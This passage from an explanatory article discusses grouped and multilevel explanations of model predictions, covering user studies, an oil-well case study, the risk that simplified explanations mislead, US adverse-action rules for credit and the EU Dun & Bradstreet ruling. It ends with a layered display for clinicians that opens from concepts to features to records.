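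The researchers tested the method with 30 data scientists, who acted as loan officers. Each saw explanations from one of three methods, all of which presented four groups of past borrowers. They picked the most similar group for each of ten new applications and guessed the model's predicted probability of repayment.

| Method | Correct groups out of 10 | Mean squared error of the guesses |
|---|---|---|
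| Multilevel tree | 7.5 | 0.033 |
| Separate explanations, clustered afterwards | 0.7 | 0.109 |
| A few representative explanations | 2.9 | 0.110 |

The errors correspond to typical misses of about 18 percentage points for the tree and 33 for the alternatives. Choosing groups at random would give 2.5 correct answers, so one alternative was close to chance and the other was well below it. The study had no comparison group without an explanation. But if the model's predictions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, always answering 50% would give an error of only 0.083, so the two weaker explanations may have been worse than none.

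This is good evidence that poor groups can mislead people. It doesn't show that having several levels helps, because every participant saw only one.

A case study from the oil industry supports the middle levels more directly. A model predicted one type of pump failure from sensor readings at 2,500 wells. At a middle level, experts noticed two groups that had the same type of pump but from different manufacturers, and the pumps behaved differently. Neither the explanations for single wells nor the overall explanation showed this clearly. In a second test, an expert supplied the manufacturer groups in advance, and the method reproduced them. This increased the expert's trust, but the study didn't measure whether pump maintenance improved.

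### Liking an explanation and deciding better

Both experiments measured how well people could predict a model's output, which is different from making good decisions. Suppose a lender's model approves every dentist who applies, even those who are unlikely to repay. A loan officer who learns this rule from an explanation can predict the model's decision on any dentist's application and still approve bad loans.

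None of these studies measured whether concepts help doctors or loan officers make better decisions in their own work. The fraud-review experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues came closer to testing decisions. In it, explanations of single features raised confidence but not accuracy.

A useful trial would give clinicians the same cases and risk scores, and randomly assign them to see no explanation, a list of codes, a few concepts, or concepts they can open to see the codes. It should report results separately for cases where the model is wrong, because doctors who use the model very differently can have the same overall accuracy. Suppose the model is correct for 90 of 100 patients. A doctor who always agrees with it is also correct for 90. So is a doctor who catches five of the model's ten errors but wrongly overrules it for five other patients. The second doctor might do much better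 with an explanation that shows which objections are sound.

### Useful simplifications and convincing stories

An explanation can leave out detail and still be useful. Philosophers such as Will Fleisher and Emily Sullivan have compared explanations of AI with idealizations in science. For example, a physics teacher ignores air resistance when calculating how long a stone takes to fall from a roof. The answer is slightly wrong, but students learn that it depends mostly on the height of the roof and the strength of gravity. Similarly, a "kidney disease" bar could give a doctor real understanding of a prediction without listing a dozen codes.

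A simple account may persuade people without informing them. A physics teacher who leaves out air resistance knows that it hardly affects a stone but greatly affects a feather. Someone reading a chart usually can't tell whether the missing detail has a small or large effect.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found examples that support this worry. One method explained the class "bathroom" with toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. These are plausible, but each was harder for a network to learn than "bathroom" itself, so the model may not have recognised bathrooms that way. Another method explained "hockey arena" with grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used one set of labelled photos, and with "plaything" and "road" when it used another, although the model hadn't changed. A reader who saw only the first explanation would have had little reason to doubt it.

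This dispute is easier to settle for a particular chart than in general, because we can ask whether the missing detail would change what the reader concludes or does. Merging two diabetes codes with similar effects hides little that matters. Merging a disease with the drug that treats it hides more, because a doctor can stop the drug. The exchange test can distinguish the two cases.

Some omissions are deliberate. Zytek and colleagues imagine a developer whose reoffending model raises the predicted risk for Black defendants, and who hides this by grouping race under "socioeconomic factors". The comparison with science doesn't justify this omission, because a defendant would need the missing detail to challenge the prediction.

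### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The law sometimes sets how specific an explanation must be. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough under Regulation B.

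The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice should therefore be short, but each reason must be specific.

The bureau applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In May 2022, it confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). The second circular, released in September 2023 and published in the Federal Register the following April, dealt with reasons that are too broad (CFPB, 2024). If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop or what they buy, "purchasing history" would probably be insufficient, and the lender would probably have to name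 the type of shop or goods. A lender that refuses someone because of their profession shouldn't write "insufficient projected income", even if it believes the profession affects future income.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

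The duty to give specific reasons remains, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B rather than the circulars. Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, last checked on 24 August 2026, still includes a warning against ticking the closest reason on the sample form. In its example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The shopping example is no longer current guidance, but a lender would still be taking a risk by writing "purchasing history".

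A concept's name is therefore often too broad for the notice, but grouping can still help the lender choose what to include. Suppose four features that count late payments lower an applicant's score by 10, 9, 8 and 8 points, and a high card balance lowers it by 7. If the notice has room for four reasons and lists the four largest features, it will mention only late payments. Grouping the features gives −35 for late payments and −7 for the balance, so the lender can describe the late payments precisely in one reason and still include the balance.

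A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender uses a credit score. The lender must disclose the key factors that lowered the score, usually no more than four, in order of their effect. As in the invented risk score example, summed and group values can produce different orders, so the lender should choose one calculation and use it for every applicant. Even after disclosing these factors, the lender must still give its reasons for the refusal.

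### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The leading case on what this means for credit scoring is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

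An expert for the Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. But the Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. Even if the calculation is complex, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used.

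The judges added that a national court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. For example, the company might say, "With the same data and a different address, your score would have been high enough." This would help the woman contest the decision, though it would not give her a practical way to get a phone.

A few concepts could meet the demand for a short explanation, but a bar labelled "socio-demographic profile" would not tell the person assessed which data it covers unless the label added "date of birth, address and sex". Even a simple explanation must also be faithful to the calculation actually used. If the national court confirms that the real assessment differed from the "equal weighting" result, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference.

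The company can't avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. European law requires a company to explain more about how it used someone's data than US law does, since a US lender needn't explain how a factor affected the decision.

### A display that opens from concepts to records

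A layered display can meet several of these needs without putting everything on the first screen. The table shows an example for the patient who scores 9 on the invented risk score, using invented records. A doctor first sees only the left column, then opens a concept to see its features, and opens a feature to see the record behind it.

| Concept | Feature | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease: +5 | Chronic kidney disease (N18.9): +5 | Diagnosis entered on 12 January, with blood test results |
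| Heart: +4 | Heart failure (I50.9): +6.5 | Diagnosis entered on 3 March, with a heart scan |
| | Heart drug: −2.5 | Prescribed on 3 March, stopped on 20 May |

The left column uses group Shapley values and the middle column uses Owen values, so the features' values always add up to their concept's value. The display should mark the heart bar as combining contributions in opposite directions. It should also mention the three-way interaction, because that interaction makes the drug's negative bar easy to misread.

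Different readers can start at different levels of detail. A surgeon may want to see the heart scan first, while an auditor may start with the features. A refused loan applicant should first see the specific reason, such as "two payments more than 60 days late", under the heading "payment history". Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that detailed explanations can reveal too much about a model's internals, and they suggest limiting the levels each user can see. For example, a lender could show applicants their own records without publishing the whole formula.

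In this example, the doctor finds a mistake in the right-hand column. The patient stopped taking the drug in May, but the model still counts it. After the doctor corrects the record, the score falls to 7, with +5 for the heart and +2 for kidney disease. The heart now ranks first because the three-way interaction that had raised the kidney bar is gone.
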